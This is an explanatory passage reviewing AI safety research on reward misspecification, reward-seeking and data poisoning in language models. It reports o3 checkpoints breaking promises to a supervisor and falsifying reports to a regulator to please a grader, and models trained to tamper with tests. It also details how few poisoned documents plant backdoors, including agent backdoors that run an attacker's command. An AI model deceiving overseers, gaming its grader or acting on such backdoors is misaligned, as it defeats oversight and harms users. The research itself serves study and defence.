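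But an error on 5 per cent of questions is a small loss of performance, as Simplicia expected. The difference between noise and bias explains why the errors remain, though not why they should be fatal. For that, Yudkowsky relies on his second claim, about maximising the reward.

### Must a reward be roughly right everywhere?

Eli Tyre and John Wentworth debated that step in 2023, in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre accepts that a reward learned from people will be wrong in places, but asks why being slightly off in a predictable direction should lead to catastrophe. Wentworth replies that small errors are harmless if the reward is approximately right everywhere. But he thinks "bias" is a misleading word, because it suggests nearly correct ratings, when in many situations people's ratings are spectacularly far from what they want. He does allow that larger errors may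 not matter where both the reward and the true value are very low, since an optimiser avoids those cases anyway.

Even a few bad regions could matter a lot. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful but exploits a blind spot of the raters, so that it gets a higher rating than any honest plan. A system that compares a number of random plans and carries out the one with the highest rating will choose a harmful plan whenever there is one among them.

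| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

Every row of the table uses the same reward, which is wrong about only 0.1 per cent of plans. The rows differ in how hard the system searches for a high rating. A chatbot that imitates typical good answers is near the top of the table, and a system that searches widely for the highest-scoring plan is near the bottom.

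A commenter under the exchange points out that hard optimisation does not always ruin the result. Suppose a plan's rating is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread. A plan rated 6 then has an expected true value of 3, and one rated 10 has an expected true value of 5. Harder selection still finds better plans, though only half of the apparent gain is real. Harder selection fails in the table because the errors there are rare and enormous, while the true values are not. A second commenter doubts that errors in a misspecified reward would be independent of the true value, and the first agrees that this assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

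Tyre also disputes the idea that the problem arises only in unfamiliar situations. At 20, he decided to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and ended up reading lighter books. In Wentworth's example, he remembers the queues as perhaps 30 per cent of a day at a theme park, although they took up 95 per cent of it, so a rating based on his memory would be far too favourable.

### Learning a concept and aiming at it

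Tyre then suggests that enough data could solve the problem. A trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations might teach an AI a "pretty good" concept of happiness that excludes variations people would find horrifying. Wentworth agrees that an AI would learn such a concept, probably even without labels. He also thinks things might turn out all right if the AI actually aimed at it, and notes that this is consistent with item 20, which is about a system that optimises hard for the ratings.

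He worries that training would make the AI aim at something other than human happiness. A capable system would have concepts of both human happiness and the process that produces the ratings. Whenever the two would lead to different actions, acting on the second earns a higher reward, so training strengthens the second. Developers could penalise the AI for capturing raters in a simulation, but a system that aims at real ratings would avoid this only because the real raters would mark it down. Outside the simulation, capturing the raters would improve its ratings.

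Tyre answers that this argument leaves out the order in which a system learns. Early in training, the system has no detailed model of the raters, and "don't hurt the humans" is a much easier rule to learn. Such rules may become part of its motivation first, and a system that later understands its training might even protect them from change. He concedes that this requires the system to generalise by just the right amount. It has to get from "stabbing people is bad" and "shooting people is bad" to a general respect for people's bodies, without going on to the more general rule "do whatever gets a good rating".

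Wentworth expects simple learned rules to matter less in more capable systems, which would rely more on explicit models and planning. Tyre finds that plausible but uncertain, and guesses that GPT-4 was closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. He accepts Wentworth's argument as a good guess about superintelligence, but has little confidence in any such guess.

In experiments on noisy labels, networks learned simple patterns before complicated exceptions, which partly supports Tyre's reply. A full model of a human rater is complicated, but a preference for longer or more agreeable answers is simple, perhaps simpler than a preference for correct ones, so a network could learn it just as early. Tyre's argument is therefore stronger against plots to capture the raters than against flattery and padding.

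### Evidence that training shifts models towards the grader

Ordinary tests cannot show whether a model has learned to do what its developers intend or what its grader rewards, because both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be anything that scores the model's outputs, and in these tests it was mostly an automatic code grader.

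The method changes those beliefs and measures what happens:

1. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on about 9,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and academic papers.
2. For one copy, the documents state that the grader rewards one coding style and that users prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the two preferences are swapped.
3. Both copies then write code. The more each copy's style follows its own grader's preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

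The documents describe preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the copies cannot simply imitate what they read. The documents also set the grader against another party, because if they mentioned only the grader, a model might conclude that users want what the grader wants and change its style to please them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. In all three comparisons, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, averaged over 14 coding tests. Comparisons without the grader changed much less, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to what the documents said about anyone's preferences.

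Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to complete the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
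|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what the grader rewarded in both cases, against its developer's stated wishes. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two other models on coding tasks in a way that led them to tamper with the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

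These results support Wentworth's claim that rewarding a model can strengthen its orientation towards whatever gives the reward. They also fit Tyre's guess that this influence grows late in training, but give little support to his hope that earlier, simpler rules persist. However, the o3 evidence comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method is also better at detecting changes in orientation than at measuring its absolute level. When Højmark and colleagues tested it on a model they had trained to please users, that model still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, though less than before that training. The results also don't show that any of these models is oriented only towards its grader.

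### Learning from a biased majority

If most raters share a bias, the ratings alone cannot reveal it. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) proposes a way to learn the right behaviour despite such a bias, with some outside help. It treats each rating as the sum of the true reward, a systematic bias and random noise.

The first proof shows that learning efficiently from biased ratings guarantees a lasting loss. Suppose the action with the highest average rating is worth Δ less than the truly best one. After T steps, a method that reliably finds the top-rated action has lost at least about TΔ in true reward, minus a term that grows slightly faster than the square root of T. With Δ = 0.5, the loss per step approaches 0.5. Learning faster does not prevent this loss, because the method just settles on the wrong action sooner.

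In one simulation, an agent moves around a grid that contains a goal worth +20, lava worth −50 and a "candy" square with a true value of −0.1. Four fifths of the simulated raters score the candy at +10. If the others report its true value, the mean rating is about 8 and the median is 10, so agents trained on either the mean or the median head for the candy.

A more sophisticated method, Dawid–Skene, estimates raters' reliability from how well they agree with the others. In a simpler simulation, where the learner repeatedly chose among ten options, the method worked very well when 20 per cent of raters were biased but broke down once they were in the majority. Biased raters then mostly agree with one another, so the method scores them as reliable.

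Ghasemi and Crowley's own method relies on a few facts, which they call axioms, that the developer can check without asking the raters. All raters start with equal weight. Periodically, the program compares their scores with an axiom and multiplies each rater's weight by e^(−η × discrepancy), where η sets how quickly the weights change. In the grid, the axiom is that lava is worth −50, while the biased raters score it at −1, a discrepancy of 49. With η = 0.5, one of the values tested in the simpler simulation, a single check would cut their weight by a factor of more than 40 billion. The method recovered the right behaviour when 80 per cent of raters were biased, but failed when all of them were, because no truthful ratings were left to learn from.

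The axiom is only about the lava, but it helps indirectly with the candy because the same raters misjudge both. The proof assumes that truthful raters agree with the axioms more than biased raters do, by some minimum margin. The checks must also be accurate, because a rater can keep its influence if its bias is no more than twice the checks' typical error. Ghasemi and Crowley consider the main limitation to be that people must write the axioms by hand.

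Human raters may be harder to sort into reliable and unreliable groups than simulated ones. People who reliably notice arithmetic mistakes may still prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and weighting raters by their accuracy on arithmetic would then give these people more influence. To give less weight to the 60 per cent who choose flattery, a developer would need independently verified answers to the kind of question on which people like to be flattered.

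## Does more clean data wash out poisoned examples?

Experiments on language models mostly suggest that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training set. If so, adding clean data does not protect a model from an attacker who plants 250 documents on the web, even though it shrinks their share. Clean examples outweigh poisoned ones only where both affect the same prediction, and ordinary text hardly ever contains the backdoor's trigger. In some recent experiments, clean examples even made a backdoor stronger.

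### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on this question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

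Souly and colleagues tested the backdoor by having the models continue ordinary text with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly degraded. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest one.

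The result also held for a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. For this test, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The backdoor's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whatever their share. The main exception was that the model needed more of them when many fell into the same mini-batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

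Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, gave similar results. Here the backdoor made Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the success rate, with n for the total number of examples and β for the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

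To keep the success rate constant as n grows, 0.86^β × log n has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises log n by two thirds, which only three or four extra poisoned examples offset. Other formulas might fit as well, but success also depended only weakly on n with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Making it switch to German at least 80 per cent of the time took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

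### Why the clean documents do not outvote them

These results are compatible with averaging. Suppose a model predicts a number as a + b × t, where t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The right answer is always 0, but the poisoned examples contain the trigger and give the answer as 10. With the loss ½(a + bt − y)², where y is the answer in the data, the gradients are:

| Example | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
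|---|---|---|
| Clean | a | 0 |
| Poisoned | a + b − 10 | a + b − 10 |

Clean examples keep a near 0 but have no effect on b, so the loss is lowest at a = 0 and b = 10 however many clean examples there are. A model without b gives the same output for every input, so it settles at 10ε, where ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. If one example in a thousand is poisoned, that output is 0.01. Averaging removes almost all of the poison's effect from this simpler model because every clean example pulls its only parameter toward 0.

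The same arithmetic suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If the learning rate divided by the mini-batch size is 0.01 and a stays near 0, each poisoned example closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap between b and 10. After 250 of them, b is about 9.2. Clean examples in between lengthen training but do not change this figure. The number of poisoned examples needed did rise in GPT-3.5, from 20 to 90, when Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate sixteenfold. The calculation does not explain the sharp difference between 100 and 250 documents, since b would already be 6.3 after 100.

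Every training example with the trigger is therefore corrupted, even though such examples are a tiny share of the whole dataset. The same was true of the cats photographed at night, which annotators all labelled as dogs, but an attacker can choose a feature so rare that no correct example contains it.

A backdoor is hard to detect with ordinary measures of quality. Even if learning it lowered the loss on the poisoned tokens by 5, a very large change, the largest model's average loss over all its training text would fall by only 0.000008. When Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, each score was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

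### What later clean training removes

In a real network, no parameter responds only to the trigger, so training on clean examples changes parameters that the backdoor also uses and can weaken it. Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned Pythia models on clean text and found that the backdoor faded slowly. In one run, the attack's success rate fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of clean training steps. Models that had all started clean training with success rates near 100 per cent lost the backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned examples had been spread over the mini-batches.

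The order of the examples made a large difference in fine-tuning. When Llama trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. A similar number of clean examples had little effect when Souly and colleagues mixed the poisoned ones among them, probably because new poisoned examples kept restoring what the clean ones had weakened.

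The share of poisoned examples should start to matter when they are so rare that a model can lose what it learned from one before it reaches the next. For the gibberish backdoor, 250 documents among 260 billion tokens were evidently not rare enough.

Clean examples that contradict the planted behaviour remove it much faster than other clean data. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models with the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them on questions in German with answers in English. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30 per cent. In a poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero. But these examples targeted a known behaviour, answering in German, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples so well.

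### Damage to ordinary performance does fade

Some theoretical results, including the bound for clipped SGD, predict that a fixed number of corrupted examples matters less as the dataset grows. These results concern the loss on ordinary inputs, so they do not conflict with the experiments on backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, work out how quickly this kind of damage shrinks as the corrupted share ε falls.

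In the simplest case, the damage is proportional to ε². The corrupted examples shift the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and because the loss surface is flat at its minimum, a small shift raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of its length. The model without b, for example, settles at 10ε, so its loss on clean data is ½ × (10ε)², or 50ε². If the training set grows twentyfold and the number of corrupted examples stays the same, the damage shrinks by a factor of 400.

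Halder and colleagues did not find this pattern in language models. They varied the corrupted share ε of the training text and measured the models' perplexity on clean text. The damage followed a fractional power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training length. They proved that when the loss depends smoothly on ε and training reaches a well-defined minimum, only whole-number powers can occur, generally the second.

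They then constructed a regression problem that produces fractional powers and that they could solve exactly. It has many coordinates, and each example carries information about only one of them. A few clean examples have extremely large values and carry much of the information, so the learner cannot simply discard large values. Instead, it caps them at a level τ. A higher cap keeps more of the information but also gives each poisoned example a stronger pull. Halder and colleagues assume the best cap for each poisoned share, and the result depends on how much clean data there is per coordinate:

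- With ample data, every coordinate has many clean examples and a few poisoned ones. The clean examples dilute the error on each coordinate to about ετ, so the damage is of order (ετ)².
- With few examples per coordinate, most coordinates have no poisoned example at all. On the others, there is too little clean data to outweigh the poison, so the error there is of order τ. The damage is then of order ετ².

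With a poisoned share of 1 per cent and a cap of 10, these expressions equal 0.01 and 1. The best cap rises as the poisoned share falls, and this dependence gives the final powers of ε. The table shows these powers for data in which the chance of a value above u falls as 1/u².

| Case | Damage grows as | Reduction when ε falls to a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | ε² | 400-fold |
| Capped regression, ample data | ε | 20-fold |
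| Capped regression, few examples per coordinate | √ε | 4.5-fold |

Simulations matched both predictions for the regression problem. The link to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that the limited length of a training run acts like a cap, because training has not yet fitted the directions in which the loss surface is nearly flat.

When there are few examples per coordinate, poisoning works partly like a backdoor, because a poisoned example has its full effect wherever no clean data counteracts it. The average effect over all coordinates still falls as the poison becomes rarer. A backdoor's effect does not shrink in this way, because the attacker does not need typical inputs to contain the trigger.

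### A backdoor that survives training into an agent

Poisoning a model to output gibberish is easy, but the gibberish is also easy to notice. Poisoning would be more dangerous if it made an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, run an attacker's command. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text alone can cause this.

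In one experiment, researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of this data, or about 500,000 documents. The researchers then turned the models into agents with three stages of clean training: imitating good answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. They tested two triggers. One was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

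Hu and colleagues gave each model about 1,000 prompts per trigger, with 32 attempts at each prompt. Their headline figure is the share of prompts for which at least one attempt contained the planted command. The table compares this with the share of all attempts that contained it, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | File path, at least once in 32 | File path, per attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 | Rare string, per attempt |
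|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The higher figures matter for an attacker who needs only one success over many uses. A user who makes a single request containing the file path runs a risk closer to 51 per cent with the largest model. The risk also varies between prompts. About 7 per cent of prompts had no success in 32 attempts, which would almost never happen if every attempt had the same 50.9 per cent chance.

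All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same poisoned share, so the increase down the table comes from model size. However, individual training runs varied widely around these averages. With the file-path trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24 to 84 per cent.

The clean stages did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate with the file path was 92.0 per cent after the first stage, 91.3 per cent after the second and 92.7 per cent after the third. It was 30 per cent before the first stage because the model had not yet learned the agent response format. Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one.

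This durability contrasts with the quick removal of the language-switching backdoor. One difference is that German questions with English answers directly contradicted the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues' clean data taught the agents to use commands, but probably contained little that contradicted the planted association. They suggest a similar explanation but did not test it by adding contradictory examples.

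The agent experiments also show that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough, since agents trained with that number never produced the planted command, at any size or with either trigger. A larger fixed number did not give a constant result either. When Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger into datasets that grew with the model, the attack succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time in the smallest model, 20.8 per cent in the middle one and 0.8 per cent in the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the variation. The style of the poisoned documents also mattered. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, documents making up 0.1 per cent of the data succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time when written in the first style and 3.2 per cent when written in a second.

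The finding that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant therefore applies to particular backdoors, and more complex behaviour can require far more poison. But even 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the text, affected the largest model. The final agent produced the command at least once on 1.4 per cent of prompts containing the rare trigger string, and never on the same tasks without it.

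### Clean examples that make a backdoor stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean examples made a backdoor stronger. The title refers to homeopathy, whose practitioners wrongly believe that dilution strengthens a remedy.

Clarke and colleagues' simplest example uses the handwritten digits of MNIST. They fine-tuned a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they tested the network on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added, it mistook 9.8 per cent of them for a 7.

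Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised the figure to 60.5 per cent. Without these images, the network could fit the poisoned ones by learning to label low digits as sevens. The added images contradicted that rule, which left the patch as the best predictor of the label. Adding the same number of fives, sixes, eights and nines lowered the figure to 6.2 per cent, so enlarging the dataset was not enough to raise it.

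Another experiment studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on answers that cheated on small tasks, under a prompt that asked for cheating. Developers sometimes use such prompts in training so that the model behaves well when the prompt is absent. The clean examples were the model's own earlier answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary prompt.

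Every training set had 970 examples, so more clean examples meant fewer bad ones. When all 970 were bad, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to general questions under the special prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before fine-tuning. With 194 bad examples and 776 clean ones, the rate was 15.7 per cent under the special prompt but 4.5 per cent under the ordinary one. These rates come from the point in each training run where misalignment under the special prompt was highest, so they may slightly overstate the final effect.

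The increase in misalignment depended on how similar the clean examples were to the bad ones. When the clean examples came from general instructions instead of similar tasks, the misalignment rate was 9.7 per cent. With school mathematics problems, it was 6.0 per cent, no higher than without clean data.

The effect was larger in a less natural experiment. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a second copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data if both started from the same parameters. The second copy never answered in German. But when the training data also included 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, it answered 72 per cent of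 Michael's questions in German and never used German with other users.

Longer training does not explain this. The model gave no German answers after training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, and at most 4 per cent of its answers were in German after training on 100,000 different poisoned lists. Someone who tested the poisoned lists separately would have concluded that they were harmless.

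### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a model like the one with a and b above, plus a penalty for large parameter changes. Each poisoned example contains both the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, the name Michael. The model can attribute the trait to either. Let s be the part of the trait that it attributes to the task and t the part that it attributes to the trigger, on a scale where 1 is the whole trait. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

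n_p × (1 − s − t)² + (a + q × n_c) × s² + c × t²

The first term measures how badly the model fits the poisoned examples. The constants a and c set the penalty on each part, so a no longer stands for a prediction. The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they add a penalty for attributing the trait to the task.

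Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. The task takes up most of each example, while the trigger is a single name, so a small parameter change is enough to tie the trait to the task. For illustration they use a = 50 and c = 1,500. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the part attributed to the trigger:

t = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the last fraction is 1,500/50, or 30, and t is 1/31.3, or about 3 per cent. Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same task lowers that fraction to 1,500/5,050, or about 0.3, and raises t to 63 per cent.

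| Clean examples of the same task | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so only the last column affects the answer. Without clean data, the model learns the trait but connects it with lists of numbers, where nobody would notice it. More poison does not change this, and neither does unrelated clean data (q = 0). With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, t is still about 3 per cent.

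The formula also limits what clean data can do, because t cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however many clean examples there are. This maximum is 77 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples but only 6 per cent for 100. Clarke and colleagues did find a minimum number of poisoned examples in the German experiment, where Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones to pick up the trait.

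Measurements inside the network support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the network's internal state in the direction that an instruction to answer in German moves it. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units for prompts with the name Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. After training on the mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the shift for Michael prompts was 600 units. The German instruction itself produces a shift of 736 units.

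The regression model does not account for some of the observations. Gemma 3, a smaller open model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. When the poisoned share was so low that a mini-batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding clean lists weakened the effect again. This is consistent with forgetting between poisoned examples.

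The training method also mattered. The German experiment used AdamW, a version of Adam. In a test on Gemma with equal numbers of poisoned and clean lists, between 88 and 98 per cent of the answers to Michael were in German after training with AdamW, compared with none after training with plain SGD. Adam takes relatively larger steps for parameters whose gradients are usually small, which may help a model learn from a rare feature. Clarke and colleagues say their plain SGD runs may also have been too short.

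### Clean examples with and without the trigger

Another experiment seems to show the opposite. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, also fine-tuned models on answers with an unwanted trait under a special prompt that requested it. They tested six combinations of model and trait. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the traits included flattery, writing in capitals and dangerous medical advice. When they replaced up to half of the answers under the special prompt with clean answers to the same requests, the trait weakened under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share of answers replaced.

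The two results differ because of where the clean examples appear. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the clean examples lack the trigger, so they help the model separate the trigger from the task. Dymkiewicz and colleagues put the clean examples under the same special prompt as the bad answers. This prompt acts as the trigger, and the clean and bad answers affect the same prediction.

The regression model gives the same result if it includes clean examples with the trigger. Suppose there are 100,000 clean examples without the trigger and 5,000 examples with it, and half of those 5,000 are clean. The trait then averages one half across the examples with the trigger, and t falls from 76 to 38 per cent. The model is doing ordinary averaging, but only over the inputs that contain the trigger.

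Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. With no trigger and no clean data, between 19 and 25 per cent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions washed out the effect, reducing the rate to between 3 and 6 per cent, about that of the original model. When the bad examples carried a trigger (a special prompt) and the 30,000 clean ones did not, the rate was between 3 and 5 per cent on questions without the trigger, but between 49 and 54 per cent on questions with it.

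Clean data can therefore average out a backdoor only if it includes examples that contain the trigger, or at least examples that contradict the planted behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could write such examples because they had chosen the prompt themselves, but much of the trait remained even when half the answers were replaced. A developer who trains on web text does not know which phrase or file path to include. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, because a planted command must appear at that point whatever the trigger was.

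## Do language models filter out false statements?

The web contains contradictory answers to many questions, yet language models trained on it usually give the right one. One possible explanation is that training favours true statements. In controlled experiments, small models slightly favour correct answers when the errors are unpredictable, but they learn most falsehoods that are consistent about as readily as the truth. Larger models that have already learned a subject learn some false claims less readily, mainly those that conflict with much of what they have learned.

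### Every problem solved rightly and wrongly

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same style, so a preference for either could not come from frequency.

The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, the wrong solution contained a random error and might end in 2x + 11. In another, every wrong solution to this type of problem followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the bracket, which gives 2x + 5.

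To measure a model's preference, Krestnikov calculated the correct solution's share of probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for that problem, an average of 12 in the version with random errors. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text, as cross-entropy training encourages, would score exactly 50 per cent, however it divided the other half among the wrong solutions.

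Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which makes models look better than they are. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but cannot predict which of 12 possible errors a given problem will have. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one about 4 per cent. The correct solution is then 12 times as probable as any single error, although the wrong solutions together are just as probable as the correct one.

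Krestnikov used models with 3.5 million parameters to demonstrate the issue. For each problem, the program picked one of several false rules at random and followed it to produce the wrong solution.

| Number of false rules | Correct solution beats one wrong solution | Correct share against all wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% |
| 5 | 86% | 42% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% |

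Going from one rule to two raised the success rate in paired comparisons by 32 percentage points because the models split the same probability among more errors. The total probability of the correct solutions hardly changed.

### Random errors and a consistent rule

The next table gives the main results. The last column covers only problems whose correct and wrong solutions have the same length, because shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities.

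| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct solution beats one random error | Correct share, one false rule | Same, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, only the largest of these models favoured correct solutions, by 9 points over the 50 per cent expected from frequency alone. The paired comparison suggested a 37-point advantage. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, none of the models favoured correct solutions.

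The smaller models could have scored low without preferring errors, because a model that has not mastered the arithmetic gives some probability to wrong solutions it never saw. On a related set of problems with no wrong solutions, models with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 64.1 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for models with 86 million. The smaller models could therefore have had a weak preference for the truth that went undetected.

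In a second set of texts, where each problem had either a correct or a wrong solution but not both, the correct share was 57.6 per cent at 12 million parameters and 59.4 per cent at 86 million. The cause of this measured advantage is unknown. The share leaves out wrong solutions that the program could not have produced. A model that cannot predict an error may give some probability to these solutions too, which would raise the share without any preference for the truth. Krestnikov acknowledges that the checks on models trained without errors do not rule out a bias in models trained on contradictory text.

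The most probable answer matters more to a user than the share. When they always chose the most probable next character, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 per cent of test problems after training with random errors, but 35.5 per cent after training with errors that followed a consistent rule. As in image classification, random errors are spread over many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most probable without having a majority.

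Correct solutions keep that advantage over random errors even when they are in the minority. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct share at 86 million parameters was 36 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from frequency. Errors that follow a consistent rule are not at this disadvantage. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed a false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution the higher probability on 72 per cent of problems. When 80 per cent followed it, they did so on 90 per cent of problems.

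The result was similar for ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on a mix of real Wikipedia paragraphs and copies with every "France" changed to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and so on. The models gave the true version the higher probability in only 46 to 49 per cent of new pairs.

### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment tested whether predictability is the deciding factor. The program added one of ten offsets to the correct product, and a digit in the problem determined which one. If one of the numbers ended in 3, for example, the wrong solution might always be 7 too high. A model could learn this pattern and predict the error in a new problem.

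Krestnikov used larger models here and tested them on problems that were not in the training text. To keep the comparison fair, Krestnikov calculated the shares for predictable and random errors over the same set of possible wrong solutions, about 17 per problem.

| Training text | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
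| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Error depends on one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No errors | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

When the offset depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn, the correct share was between 48 and 49 per cent. Another formula determined the error completely from all the numbers in the problem, but no model learned it, and the correct share stayed between 53 and 56 per cent, much as with random errors. A regular error is therefore as harmless as a random one if the model cannot learn the pattern.

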